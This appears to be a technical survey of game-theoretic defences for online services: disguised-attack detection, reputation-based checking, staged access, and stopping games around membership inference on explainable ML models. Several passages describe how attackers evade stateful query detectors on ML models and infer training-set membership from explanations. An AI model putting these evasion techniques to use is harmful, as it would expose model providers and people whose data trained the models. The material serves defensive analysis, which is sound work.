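A gentler attack can do more damage in total. Suppose the cost of serving an honest customer's requests varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, and a disguised attack raises the average. With one false alarm per 10,000 requests, the delay formula gives these results:

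| Extra cost per request | Information per request | Requests before the alarm | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.32 nats | 29 | $230 |
| $4 | 0.08 nats | 115 | $461 |
| $2 | 0.02 nats | 461 | $921 |
| $1 | 0.005 nats | 1,842 | $1,842 |

If an attacker halves the harm per request, detecting the attack takes four times as many requests, so the total harm doubles. An attacker with unlimited time would therefore do almost no harm per request and continue almost forever. Kazari and colleagues rule this out by requiring a minimum average harm per step, arguing that real attackers have limited time. In access control, the attacker's impatience and the risk of losing the account to a false alarm set a similar limit.

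If an attack costs at least $2 per request, the provider should tune its detector to that minimum. Kazari and colleagues run a cumulative sum tuned to the weakest attack they allow. To catch stronger attacks sooner, they also compare the total over each of several shorter recent periods with its own limit. They report that this limited the victim's losses in a benchmark traffic-routing game based on the Sioux Falls road network.

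The guarantee for the defender is weaker than the result for the attacker. As the penalty for a false alarm grows, the disguise above gives the attacker the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, but the detector is optimal only against attackers who use disguises from that one family. An attacker who knows which detector it faces may do more harm with a different distribution. The analysis also assumes that the attacker's distribution stays the same once the attack begins, so it excludes an attacker who alternates between harm and honest use.

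### A detector that expects disguise

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* examines how much a detector gains by accounting for disguised attacks. A Neyman-Pearson test catches as many attacks as possible without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. The attacker's penalty for distorting messages grows with the difference between the altered distribution and the original, and the parameter λ sets its size.

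A passive detector treats the messages as genuine. The attacker then leaves honest users' messages alone and makes a malicious user's suspicious messages rarer by a factor of e^(−1/λ), before rescaling the probabilities. If the test would catch a share P of undisguised attacks, it now catches

P·e^(−1/λ) / (P·e^(−1/λ) + 1 − P)

A test that would have caught 80% of attacks catches about 60% when λ is 1, 35% when λ is 0.5, and under 3% when λ is 0.2. It catches none when distortion carries no penalty.

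A proactive detector accounts for the distortion by using the attacker's strategy to work out what each message implies about the user's type. The attacker responds by altering honest users' messages too. It gives every message in a band the same ratio of probabilities under the two types, so the specific message within the band gives the detector no further information. The proactive detector still does better than the passive one, but worse than a detector that faces no distortion.

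These results depend on distortion carrying a penalty for the attacker. Without that penalty, the attacker can avoid every alarm from a detector that flags a message only when it is more likely to come from a malicious user than from an honest one. Perfect mimicry before a strike is one example.

The paper illustrates the theory with 25,193 connection records from a dataset of simulated traffic on a US Air Force network in the late 1990s. The detector uses only whether a login succeeded. Logins fail in about 97% of the attack records and 29% of the normal ones. Almost half the records are attacks, so detection is much easier here than on a service where attackers are rare and their logins work.

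The paper's simulations of repeated messages use failure rates of 70% for malicious users and 30% for honest ones. Both detectors approach perfect accuracy over 15 messages, but the passive one is slower to improve its detection rate and the proactive one is slower to reduce its false alarms. In a separate 20-stage simulation, the attacker's distortion also shrinks over time.

A cumulative-sum detector might perform less well. At the simulation's penalty (λ = 0.75), the attacker's best single-message distortion against a passive detector would lower a malicious user's failure rate from 70% to about 38%. If the attacker distorted every message this way, a detector tuned to a 70% failure rate would count 38% as evidence of honesty, because its scores have a positive average only when the failure rate is above 50%. The total would keep returning to zero, and the detector would raise an alarm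 only by chance. A detector tuned to 38% would detect the attacker, but after about 620 requests instead of the 27 it would need without the disguise.

A provider should tune its detector to the pattern it expects from an attacker who is hiding. Old attack records are a poor guide to that pattern if the attackers in them did not try to hide.

### Sequences of related queries

Machine-learning services have used a different signal, the similarity between a customer's queries. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. An attacker who can't download the model usually has to search for one by sending many versions of the same input. Each query may look harmless, but an honest customer rarely sends hundreds of near-copies.

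In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of each customer's queries and flagging an account when its queries were too similar to one another. They called this defence stateful because its response depends on earlier queries. They also described *query blinding*, in which an attacker transforms its queries to make the similarity harder to detect, so they did not present the defence as secure against every adaptive attacker.

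Later defences of this type stopped the existing attacks almost completely. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could adapt by first learning from the defence's responses how it behaved, then choosing queries that avoided rejection. On several datasets, this raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The 2019 design is therefore best understood as an early form of the idea.

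The refusals helped the attacker here, because it could see which queries were too close to earlier ones and which were far enough away. A provider can reveal less by delaying its response to an alarm, but it then serves more queries in the meantime. An attacker can also divide its queries among several accounts, which defeats any detector that looks at each account separately.

### Deciding when to respond

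An alarm is useful only if the provider acts on it, and some responses disrupt honest users much more than others. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) study when an organization should take each of a series of increasingly disruptive measures.

An organization runs servers for its clients behind a public gateway and can take a series of defensive measures. An early measure might drop traffic that triggers certain security alerts. The last one closes the gateway, which stops any intrusion but also cuts off every client. The attacker decides when to begin an intrusion and when to end it. Each side therefore faces a *stopping problem*, the problem of choosing the right moment to act.

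The attacker sees everything, including the alerts and the defender's past actions, while the defender sees only a weighted count of alerts. The defender uses this count to calculate the probability that an intrusion is under way, which differs from the belief in earlier sections about an account's type. The defender loses in every period of an undisturbed intrusion, gains by acting during an intrusion, and loses by acting when there is none. Each defensive action also raises the chance of stopping the intrusion in later periods.

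Hammar and Stadler prove that the optimal strategies have threshold properties. The defender acts once the probability of an intrusion is high enough. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the threshold should depend on how many measures remain. With *l* measures left, suppose the defender loses 10/*l* points for acting without an intrusion, gains 5/*l* for acting during one, and loses 5 for each period of undisturbed intrusion. A defender who looks only one period ahead should act when the probability exceeds 33% with three measures left, 40% with two, and 50% with one. The defender can then take mild measures on weak evidence and save the most disruptive one for when it is more certain.

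Thresholds also make the strategies easier to compute, because the defender has to find only a few numbers instead of a separate decision for every probability. Hammar and Stadler find these thresholds through self-play, in which a simulated attacker and defender repeatedly adapt to each other. They report that their algorithm outperformed a leading alternative on this problem. Much of the earlier work trained defenders against attackers whose strategy never changed, so it gave little indication of how those defenders would perform against attackers who adapt.

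The testbed has two parts, an emulation system and a faster simulation. The emulation system reproduces the main components of the organization's network, and Hammar and Stadler run attacks and responses on it to measure how many alerts each produces. They use those measurements in the simulation, where they develop the strategies, and then evaluate the strategies on the emulated network. This is a more demanding test than simulation alone, although the clients and attackers are still artificial and the attacker follows a fixed plan once it is inside.

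The formula for updating the probability of an intrusion includes the attacker's strategy for deciding when to begin, so a defender who gets that strategy wrong will also misread the alerts. The cumulative sum requires no assumption about when the attack will begin, but it does require a good description of what requests look like afterwards.

The game is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This assumption fits an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, but the attacker in the running example gains only a tenth of what the provider loses. The provider would therefore accept many more interruptions to avoid an intrusion than the attacker would accept to carry one out. A provider that can link suspicious requests to an account can also block that account as a last resort and keep serving everyone else, instead of closing the gateway.

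## Access rules over many rounds: random checks, limits and staged access

A detector responds only after an attack has begun. Before that, the provider can choose how often to check each account and how much access to give it, and can change both as the account's record grows.

### Clients who claim more than they deserve

On a network that offers faster service for urgent requests, a client can mark an ordinary request as urgent. Konorski (2022), in *Defending against fake VIP in scant-transparency information systems with QoS differentiation*, calls this a *fake VIP* attack when the client deliberately exploits the fact that the server skips some checks. Each request deserves either high-class or low-class service, and the client claims one of the two. The server can grant the claimed class without checking, or do the extra work of checking and grant the class that the check indicates.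 Neither side sees much of what the other does.

| | Does the client know it? | Does the server know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Class the request deserves | Yes | No |
| Class the client claims | Yes | Only if it checks |
| Result of a check | No | Only if it checks |
| Class the server grants | No | Yes |
| Client's current reputation | No | Yes |
| Cost of a check | No | Yes |

The client learns only how often it gets high-class service on average. The server can't save money by checking only the high-class claims, because it doesn't see a claim until it checks.

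The server gives the client a reputation score, where higher is worse, and trusts the client while the score is below a limit *t*. If a check finds a high-class claim on a request that looks low-class, the score rises by one with probability *y*. If the check finds a low-class claim, the score falls by one with probability 1 − *y*, so a higher *y* makes the rule stricter. The server gets no information from requests it trusts, so it moves the score at random during those requests, at rates estimated from earlier checks.

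If the client claims high-class service in a share *x* of its requests, and a check would contradict it in a share *S* of them, then in the long run

chance of trust = 1 − (y·S / ((1 − y)·(1 − x)))^t

The client's gain is the number of extra high-class claims it makes multiplied by the chance that a false claim succeeds, which falls as the client overclaims more often. Konorski proves that the client has a single best reply and that it overclaims less as y rises.

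In his numerical example, a check would put 80% of requests in the low class. The table applies his formulas, with t = 1, to a client that can predict the result of every check. The server loses 1 unit for each undeserved high-class service and 0.6 units for each check.

| Strictness (y) | Requests on which the client overclaims | Requests the server trusts | Client's gain per request | Server's loss per request |
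|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 83% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 67% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.64 | 16% | 56% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Close to 1 | Almost none | 50% | Almost 0 | 0.30 |

Checking every request would give the server a loss of 0.60. The strictest rule, under which one contradicted claim permanently ends the server's trust, halves that loss.

Whether the defence saves anything depends on the cost of a check. With t = 1, the strictest rule saves half the cost of checking everything if a check costs at most 0.8 units. Above 0.8 units, the server's alternative is to trust everyone, and the saving shrinks to zero at 1.6 units. In general, the saving reaches zero when a check costs t + 1 times the share of low-class requests. A higher t also lets the server trust more requests (80% of them when t is 4), but it leaves longer stretches without a check.

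This deterrence relies on a client who cares only about its long-run average. Losing the server's trust forever does great harm to such a client but almost none to an attacker planning a single strike. The strictest rule is also hard on honest clients. In the example, one request in eight deserves high-class service, and checks misread a tenth of those. A client that always claimed truthfully would lose the server's trust after about 160 requests on average. The server would then check all its requests and wrongly give low-class service to one in ten of the urgent ones.

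Konorski finds that when clients can't predict the checks perfectly, the server generally does better with a milder rule that tolerates some overclaiming. Clients can therefore be better off when their predictions are imperfect.

He also ran the scheme on 15,000 traffic flows, only 1.7% of them benign, from a public record of denial-of-service attacks. The reputation rule helped the server even though the attack flows came in long runs and the theory assumes independent requests. But the recorded attackers had never faced this rule, so the test shows little about how real attackers would adapt to it.

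### Checks that users can see

In Konorski's model, the client never sees a check. Tax audits and safety inspections, by contrast, are often public, and an inspector can use them to build a reputation for vigilance. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a user (the "sender") who may deceive and a provider (the "receiver") who may check. The user's choice stays private unless the provider checks, and everyone can see whether the provider checked.

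Neither side knows the other's type. The user may be an honest type that never deceives, and the provider may be a vigilant type that always checks. Two beliefs summarize the public history: the probability that the user is the honest type and the probability that the provider is the vigilant type.

A clean check raises both the provider's belief that the user is honest and users' belief that the provider is vigilant. Suppose users initially see a 10% chance that the provider is the vigilant type, which checks every request, and an ordinary provider checks 25% of the time. One check raises the 10% to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. A single unchecked request reduces users' belief that the provider is vigilant to zero, but doesn't change the provider's belief about the user's honesty.

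In equilibrium both sides follow cut-off rules. The provider checks while its belief in the user's honesty is below one cut-off, and the user deceives only while the belief in the provider's vigilance is below another. When deception becomes more tempting, the provider checks users it would previously have trusted. When checks become more expensive, it checks fewer users. Both changes also mean that the user needs stronger evidence of vigilance before it behaves. (A few sentences in the working paper give the opposite signs for the provider's cut-off, but its main proposition and its formula agree with this.)

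Lukyanov derives simple formulas for a special case. With δ again as the discount factor, a gain of *B* in every round from the next one on is worth δB/(1 − δ) today. If a check always exposes deception and ends the relationship, a user who would otherwise earn B in every round is indifferent when the provider checks with probability

(1 − δ)/δ

With δ at 0.8 and B at $1,000, the future is worth $4,000 and the required check rate is 25%. Both results happen to match the running example, although here checks never miss and the user keeps the gain even when caught. The formula also assumes that a user who survives can go on deceiving forever without being caught. If the account is worth less than $4,000, the provider has to check more often.

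The provider's cut-off for honesty in this special case is

1 − C / ((1 − δ)·B·Δ)

where *C* is the cost of a check and Δ is how much a visible check lowers the chance of deception in the next round. Suppose a dishonest user deceives half the time and a visible check stops this for one round, so Δ is 0.5. With the running example's $1.10 per check, the cut-off is 98.9%. A new account has a 98% chance of being honest, and one clean check raises this to 99.0%, so the provider stops checking after that. If the temptation doubled, the provider would stop after two clean checks. If checks cost twice as much, it wouldn't check new accounts at all.

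The provider may not need to close an account after catching a deception. Lukyanov argues that a public probation of limited length, with a check in every round, can produce the same cut-offs as ending the relationship. But in the simple calculation above, probation deters a little less than closure. To make up the difference, the provider would have to check 37% of the time before any offence if probation lasted five rounds, or 28% if it lasted ten. The extra checking may be worthwhile if checks sometimes accuse honest customers, who would then face ten rounds of inspection instead of losing their accounts.

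The cut-off rules leave the provider exposed to an attacker who mimics honest users until the checks stop. Above the cut-off, the provider learns nothing more about the account, so repeated attacks don't lower the provider's trust in it.

### Why checks should not lapse

Even correct evidence of honesty goes out of date, because someone may steal an honest account or discover a new weakness in the service. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study a provider that watches for misconduct while a hidden risk switches between high and low. Misconduct is possible only when the risk is high, and detecting it proves that the risk is high. When the provider detects nothing, its belief in high risk changes at the rate

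(rate of becoming risky)·(1 − p) − (rate of becoming safe)·p − (detection rate)·p·(1 − p)

where *p* is the current belief. In a world that never changed, the first two terms would be zero, and a long clean spell would push the belief towards zero. In a changing world it can't fall that far.

Suppose that each month thieves take over 0.1% of honestly held accounts and owners recover 4.9% of stolen ones. Without checks, thieves would hold 2% of accounts in the long run. Now suppose each thief attacks once a month, and the provider checks every request, catches 80% of attacks and investigates every alarm. The provider's estimate of the probability that a thief holds a given account never falls below about 0.12%, however long the account stays clean. If the provider then stops checking, this probability rises to almost 1% within a year, even without new evidence against the account.

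Che and colleagues compare three policies for deciding how much to check. Under a *static* policy, the provider ignores the record and uses only the long-run risk. Under a *myopic* policy, the provider uses the record but checks only when the immediate benefit justifies it. Under the *optimal* policy, the provider also considers the later value of what it learns from a check. They prove that the myopic policy does no better than the static one in the long run.

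The stolen accounts show why. If each account sends ten requests a month, the provider following the one-request rule checks while the belief is above about 0.14%. At that level, the myopic provider checks about 85% of requests, just enough to keep the belief constant. Checking and not checking cost the same at that level, so the provider gains nothing by skipping the other 15%. Only checks can lower the belief, so it never reaches a level where skipping them would save money.

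The optimal policy does better when past data is useful for predicting the risk. It keeps checking at somewhat lower beliefs, and at its own cut-off it settles on partial checking until a check detects something. Information from other sources also helps. For example, the myopic policy can do better than the static one if victims report some of the attacks that the provider misses.

Che and colleagues cite New York City's inspections for illegally divided homes. After analysts combined city records to choose which buildings to visit, the share of visits that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. That rate covers only the buildings inspectors visited, so it doesn't show whether the buildings that analysts rated as safe were dangerous.

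The theory also covers people who choose whether to offend. If the provider can't commit and checks myopically, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce misconduct, because the provider responds by checking less. The optimal policy reduces misconduct because the provider keeps checking to collect data. Offenders in the model each get one opportunity and don't plan ahead, so the model describes a large population of users better than it describes one patient attacker.

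A provider should therefore keep checking even its oldest customers at some minimum rate. When an account is stolen, these checks mainly detect misuse rather than deter it, because the thief has little standing to lose.

### Limiting what an account can reach

A provider can also use the attacker's break-even formula to set an *exposure cap*, a limit on how much harm an account can do before the provider reviews it. If the provider fixes its checking rate, the formula gives the largest strike that rate would deter. The next table lists these values for an account with $4,000 of standing and checks that catch 80% of attacks.

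| Share of requests checked | Cost per request of checks and false blocks | Largest gain from a strike that the checks deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.055 | $167 |
| 10% | $0.11 | $348 |
| 25% | $0.275 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $0.55 | $2,667 |
| 100% | $1.10 | $16,000 |

At a 25% checking rate, the cap should be a quarter of the account's standing. A new customer with $400 of standing could have access worth up to $100 to an attacker, and the provider could raise the cap as the standing grew. This ties access to what the customer would lose, so a long clean record justifies more access only if it has made the account more valuable to its holder.

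The cap has to cover the total over a period as well as each request. A limit of $100 per request still allows $5,000 in total if an attacker can make 50 requests before anyone reviews them.

### Staged access

Some accounts have so little standing to lose that no checking rate would deter a strike. The provider can still influence when the strike comes by controlling how fast access grows.

In the earlier example, the value of a strike grew by 10% a round from 1 unit to 10, and an attacker waited 24 rounds if its chance of keeping the account, multiplied by its discount factor, was 0.95. That attacker keeps waiting only if the value grows by at least 5.3% a round. If the provider lets access grow by only 5% a round, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and strikes at once for 1 unit. Honest users then need 48 rounds to reach full access instead of 25.

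Over those 48 rounds, an honest user loses the equivalent of 14 rounds of full access to slower growth. To compare this with the benefit, suppose a unit is $1,000 and the provider always loses ten times what the attacker gains. If the 0.95 comes entirely from impatience, slower growth saves the provider about $88,500 per malicious account. If it comes entirely from the risk of losing the account, the saving is only about $18,800, because 71% of waiting attackers would have lost their accounts before striking. With one malicious account for every 49 honest ones, the saving exceeds honest users' losses if they value a round of full access at less than about $129 in the first case or $27 in the second.

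A different schedule can't speed this up much. No schedule that starts at 1 unit can reach 10 units in fewer than 45 rounds without giving this attacker a reason to wait. Starting at 2 units lowers that minimum to 32 rounds but doubles what the attacker gains by striking immediately.

More patient attackers are much harder to push into striking early. With a patience of 0.99 instead of 0.95, an attacker facing 5% growth still waits for full access, and waiting is worth about 6.2 units to it, compared with 7.8 under 10% growth. To make this attacker strike at once, the provider would have to lengthen the climb to full access to about 230 rounds, which few honest customers would accept.

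#### Starting small

Economists have studied a similar approach in partnerships. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) model two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes generally start low and grow. The 2002 paper describes the most efficient equilibria, in which good and bad types separate quickly and good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic the partners are at first.

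With staged access, a provider that suspected half its new customers could begin with access worth $1 to an attacker instead of $1,000, so that even many immediate attacks would do little damage. But with the attacker described above, it would then take 180 rounds to raise access to $10,000.

The provider also has to keep to the schedule. Once the impatient attackers have struck and lost their accounts, the remaining customers look much safer, and both they and the provider would like to skip ahead to full access. An attacker who expects this will wait one round and strike for 10 units. Watson's 1999 paper on partners who can renegotiate finds that a strong condition on renegotiation selects an equilibrium that still starts small, but the 2002 paper contrasts that outcome with its own quick separation.

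Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, consider firms that give a supplier in a less developed country a trial order before a large project, to find out whether the supplier can do the work. Ability is easier to test than intent, because a waiting attacker can pass a harmless trial whenever it likes, while an incapable supplier can't succeed just by deciding to.

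### Comparing the levers

Besides checks and caps, a provider can delay results or give less useful answers. Each measure limits a different kind of damage.

| Lever | Damage it prevents in the running example | Cost to honest users | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks on 25% of requests | One strike in five, and all strikes by attackers who would lose at least four times what they would gain | One request in 200 refused | Attackers with little standing |
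| Exposure cap that halves the value of a strike | Half the damage from each strike | Anyone who needs more must wait or ask | Attackers with many accounts |
| Holding each result until ten requests have passed the random checks | 89% of the harm from an attacker who attacks every time | Every result arrives late | Single strikes |
| Degraded answers | Part of what each answer is worth to an attacker | Everyone gets worse answers | Attacks that work with rough answers |

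A cap and random checks work well together. If a cap halves the attacker's gain to $500, the checking rate needed for deterrence falls from 25% to 14%, which saves the provider about 12 cents a request. If each honest request that exceeds the cap costs $5, the saving covers this as long as at most about 2.5% of honest requests exceed the cap. The cap also halves the damage from any attacker who isn't deterred.

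Degraded answers that halved the attacker's gain would save the same 12 cents. But every honest user would receive them too, so they are worthwhile only if the average user loses less than about 12 cents of value per request. A cap is therefore likely to be better when attackers need far more requests than most customers do, and degraded answers are likely to be better when attackers need much more precision.

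Delaying results helps because checks on later requests can expose an attacker before earlier results leave the service. At a 25% checking rate, each harmful request has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, and ten have an 89% chance of raising at least one. An attacker who sends one harmful request and then only harmless ones gains almost nothing from continuing, but the provider has only one 20% chance of catching it. False alarms during the hold would further delay about 5% of honest results. An ambulance dispatcher can't use a service that holds results, though a customer exporting last year's records might not mind the wait.

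Konorski mentions several other defences against undeserved high-class claims. A network can move suspicious traffic to the slow lane instead of refusing it, which does less harm to an honest client flagged by mistake. It can also require payment or the solution to a computational puzzle for each request, or add enough capacity that overclaiming no longer crowds anyone out. Extra capacity helps only when the harm is congestion, so it wouldn't protect a customer database.

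### What to publish and what to keep secret

Checks can deter only attackers who know about them, and uncertainty about the policy can give attackers a reason to wait. But attackers can exploit some of what they learn.

Konorski's client becomes much more dangerous if it discovers when the server trusts it, because it can then overclaim on every trusted request and behave honestly on the rest. In the numerical example, with the strictest rule, the server's loss rises from 0.30 to 0.70 units per request, more than the 0.60 it would lose by checking everything. The server can't notice the change because it sees no claims on requests it trusts. Guessing when the server trusts it seems less harmful. In *Double-Blind Reputation vs. Intelligent Fake VIP Attacks in Cloud-Assisted Interactions*, Konorski (2018) analysed clients that try to work out from their own conduct whether the server currently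 trusts them. He found that such clients may gain, but the server was not visibly worse off.

The server should keep the cost of a check secret for a different reason. If it doesn't know how clients will respond, it can announce a series of trial policies, watch the responses, and adopt the best policy. But a client who knows the server's costs can respond misleadingly during the trials and steer the server towards a policy that suits the client. In this scheme the server announces how strict it will be but reveals neither the client's current score nor the cost of a check.

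Lukyanov also considers checks that users can't see, and finds that publishing more of the clean results strengthens deterrence. Each published result improves the user's reputation for honesty, so the user has more to gain from behaving well. In Che and colleagues' model, by contrast, the optimal policy loses its whole advantage over the static one if potential offenders see the same detection history as the provider, because they can then adjust their conduct to the provider's current belief. The two results are compatible because Lukyanov's user has a lasting reputation to protect, while the offenders in the other model have none and the data only helps them judge how closely the provider is watching.

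A public rule that reduces checks after a fixed number of clean requests reveals when to strike. Suppose the provider announces that it will cut its checking rate from 25% to 5% after 1,000 clean requests. If an account's standing is still worth $4,000, a $1,000 strike then gains the attacker $800 on average. An attacker who can mimic honest users for free only has to send 1,000 clean requests before striking.

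The provider could instead publish an average rate of 25% and secretly check some accounts at 5% and others at 45%. An attacker who thinks both rates equally likely expects to gain nothing from a strike, just as they would if every account were checked at 25%. The provider can use private evidence to decide which accounts to check more often. This works only if attackers can't infer their rate from their own record, so the number of clean requests alone is a poor basis for assigning accounts.

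Attackers can still learn from false alarms which group they are in. A harmless request has a 0.1% chance of being refused at the lower checking rate and 0.9% at the higher one. After 500 harmless requests without a refusal, an attacker can be 98% sure that it is in the lightly checked group, so the provider has to reassign accounts well before then.

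## Two games worked out for machine-learning services

Kumari and colleagues combine belief, waiting and blocking in one model of a service that explains its predictions. A game from the US Naval Research Laboratory leaves out blocking and addresses how much protection each query needs. Both papers are mainly theoretical, and their examples use neural networks far smaller than those in current services.

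### What an explanation gives away

The malicious customer in the explanation game wants to know whether a particular record, such as a patient's hospital file, was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a patient's file was in the data also learns that patient's diagnosis.

The attacker looks at an explanation's variance, which measures how unequal the features' contributions to the prediction are:

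variance = sum over all features of (contribution − average contribution)²

A model is usually most confident about records it was trained on. Small changes to such a record barely affect the output, so the contributions tend to be small and their variance low. In an attack that Shokri, Strobel and Zick published in 2021, the attacker classifies a record as part of the training data if the variance is at or below a cut-off. The attacker can't see the training data, but Kumari and colleagues assume it can find the cut-off through repeated queries. They ask how long the attacker should continue and when the system should block it.

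### Variance that grows at random

They treat the variance X as a quantity that changes a little at every instant. Part of the change is steady growth at a rate μ, called the drift. The rest is random, and its typical size is σ, the volatility. Both parts are proportional to X, so X always stays above zero. Mathematicians call this process *geometric Brownian motion*, and financial economists use it to model share prices:

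dX = μ·X·dt + σ·X·dW

Here dt is a short interval of time and dW is a random shock that averages zero. With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 20% a month, a variance that starts at 100 has about a two-in-three chance of being between 82 and 122 a month later.

The comparison with share prices is doubtful. A shareholder has to wait for the price to move, but a customer chooses each query, and each query produces its own explanation. An attacker who wanted a high variance could presumably ask about a suitable input straight away. Kumari and colleagues assume that the attacker's best queries would happen to produce this process. Their model covers when the attacker should stop, but leaves open how the attacker finds those queries.

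### The chance that the user is honest

The system keeps a probability π that the user is honest, which is one minus the belief in earlier sections. It adds more noise to its explanations when π is low. Until the user attacks, the system updates π from its starting value π₀ by the rule

π = 1 / (1 + (1 − π₀)·R)

where R measures how close the variance has come to the cut-off. Once the system detects an attack, π drops to zero and stays there.

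Bayes' rule would instead give π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)·R), where R is the chance that a malicious user would have behaved normally so far. The two formulas nearly agree when π₀ is close to 1. But the published rule can't give a value below one half, because (1 − π₀)·R is never more than 1. If only 10% of users were honest and the record contained no evidence either way (R = 1), Bayes' rule would leave π at 10%, while the published rule would raise it to 53%.

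In the running example, π₀ is 98%, and under either formula π stays between 98% and 100% until the strike. A waiting attacker would therefore receive explanations with almost as little noise as anyone else's. Noise that depends on π can restrain only users the system already has reason to suspect.

### When each side should stop

Each side faces a stopping problem, and both discount future payoffs at a rate r, which must be higher than μ.

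While the user continues, its position has some value F, which depends on X. A fair return on that value has to equal the growth expected from the drift, plus the effect of the random shocks, plus the income from the current explanation:

r·F = μ·X·F′ + ½·σ²·X²·F″ + ψ·X

F′ is the rate at which F changes with X, F″ is the rate at which F′ changes, and ψ·X is the current income. The system's position satisfies the same equation with its own income. The solution is

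F = A₁·X^β₁ + A₂·X^β₂ + ψ·X/(r − μ)

The last term is the value of collecting the income forever, and the other two reflect the option to stop later. The exponents β₁ > 1 and β₂ < 0 are the two solutions of ½·σ²·β·(β − 1) + μ·β = r.

Two conditions then determine the best stopping point. *Value matching* requires continuing and stopping to be worth the same there. *Smooth pasting* requires both values to change at the same rate as X changes, since otherwise the player could do better by stopping slightly earlier or later. For the attacker, these conditions give a target variance of

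l = β₁/(β₁ − 1) · d·(r − μ)/(M − P)

where *d* is the cost of dropping the disguise, M is the income rate from a successful attack, and P is the rate from continuing to look honest. (Kumari and colleagues write the two conditions as inequalities, but the formula follows only if they hold exactly.)

The extra gain from attacking must be β₁/(β₁ − 1) times its cost. Suppose that cost is the $4,000 of standing the attacker loses when it stops behaving like an honest user, the discount rate is 5% a month, and the drift is 2%.

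| Volatility per month | Required multiple of the cost | Extra gain at which the attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | $6,700 |
| 20% | 2.72 | $10,900 |
| 40% | 5 | $20,000 |

More randomness makes waiting more attractive, because the attacker can take advantage of a lucky rise and does not have to strike after a fall. The waiting rule in the earlier section left out this effect because it assumed that the attacker could predict how its access would grow.

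The system's highest tolerable variance has the same form:

u = β₁/(β₁ − 1) · c·(r − μ)/(k − rₑ)

Here *c* is the cost of detection, *k* is the system's reward rate for blocking an attacker, and rₑ is its reward rate for serving a user. The damage from a successful attack does not appear, because the proof assumes the system always blocks the attacker in time. With 20% volatility, the system would wait until the gain from blocking was 2.72 times the cost of detection, which would be reckless if the attacker could strike first.

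### The boundaries U(π) and L(π)

Each side's stopping point can vary with π. The system blocks the user as soon as the variance reaches U(π). A malicious user imitates honest customers while the variance is below L(π) and attacks with some probability when it is at or above L(π). If the variance reaches L(π) and the user does not attack, the system has more reason to trust the user, so π rises and L(π) rises too.

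At the system's boundary, blocking has to be worth as much as continuing. Kumari and colleagues derive a formula that amounts to

U(π) = c·(r − μ)/(k − rₑ) × (β₂·J^β₁ − β₁·J^β₂) / ((β₂ − 1)·J^β₁ − (β₁ − 1)·J^β₂)

where J is the ratio L(π)/U(π). (Their final line omits *c*, although the line before it includes it.) The part before the multiplication sign is the variance at which blocking just pays for itself. The part after it is a multiple, which at 20% volatility is 2.72 when L(π) is far below U(π), 2.02 when it is half of U(π), and 1 when the two are equal.

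As π rises, L(π) gets closer to U(π) and U(π) falls, so the system tolerates less variance from users it trusts more, which seems backwards. This happens because π affects U(π) only through L(π). At the boundary, the proof uses the payoff from blocking a user already identified as malicious, which leaves out the chance that the user is honest. The payoff table also gives honest users and the system the same income after a block as before it, so a false block carries no penalty in this game, unlike in the sensor-access game. A provider therefore can't use the model to decide how to balance security against quality of service.

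For the attacker, the boundary is where the payoff from stopping, λ, equals the value of receiving explanations forever:

L(π) = λ·(r − μ)/P

The payoff λ depends on both L(π) and π, so it has to be specified before anyone can solve this equation. In the 2024 simulations it is

λ = X·(0.8·log(2π) + π)/b

where *b* is a constant chosen for each explanation method. This choice causes a problem. At the boundary X equals L(π), so L(π) appears as a factor on both sides of the equation and cancels out. What remains is a condition on π, which says nothing about how high the boundary should be. The payoff in the 2022 simulations has the same defect. The curves plotted in the two papers must therefore depend on some further choice in the simulation.

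### Conditions for a unique equilibrium

In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each side's choice depends only on the current state of the game and is a best reply in every state the game could reach. Here, the state consists of the variance and π.

To show that there is only one such equilibrium, Kumari and colleagues place L(π) between two curves. The upper curve, L⁺, is the variance the user sees when the system adds the least noise, and the lower curve, L⁻, is what it sees with the most. Both rise with π, and the equilibrium is where they first meet, provided that the system has not blocked the user by then. The curves should meet only once if a certain function of their ratio ς = L⁺/L⁻ always increases. The condition for this is

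(β₂/ς^(β₂+1))·[L⁺·(λ′ − P/(r − μ)) − β₁·(λ − P·L⁺/(r − μ))] ≥ (β₁/ς^(β₁+1))·[β₂·(λ − P·L⁺/(r − μ)) − L⁺·(λ′ − P/(r − μ))]

where λ′ is the rate at which the attack payoff changes with the variance.

With the payoffs used in the simulations, this condition doesn't help. Those payoffs are proportional to the variance, so both expressions in square brackets are zero at the boundary, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true for any ratio. The existence proof also lets ς run from 0 to 1, although the upper curve divided by the lower one can't be less than 1. The general approach may still be sound, since economists have solved related games, but these proofs don't establish a unique equilibrium for the cases simulated.

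### The experiments

In the 2022 version, Kumari and colleagues used MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network, to label 500 pictures of flowers. They reduced each explanation to a single number, estimated the mean and spread of those numbers, and used these estimates to simulate later explanations. The system blocked the attacker in time when the explanations came from Integrated Gradients, saliency maps or layer-wise relevance propagation, but the attacker succeeded when they came from Gradient*Input.

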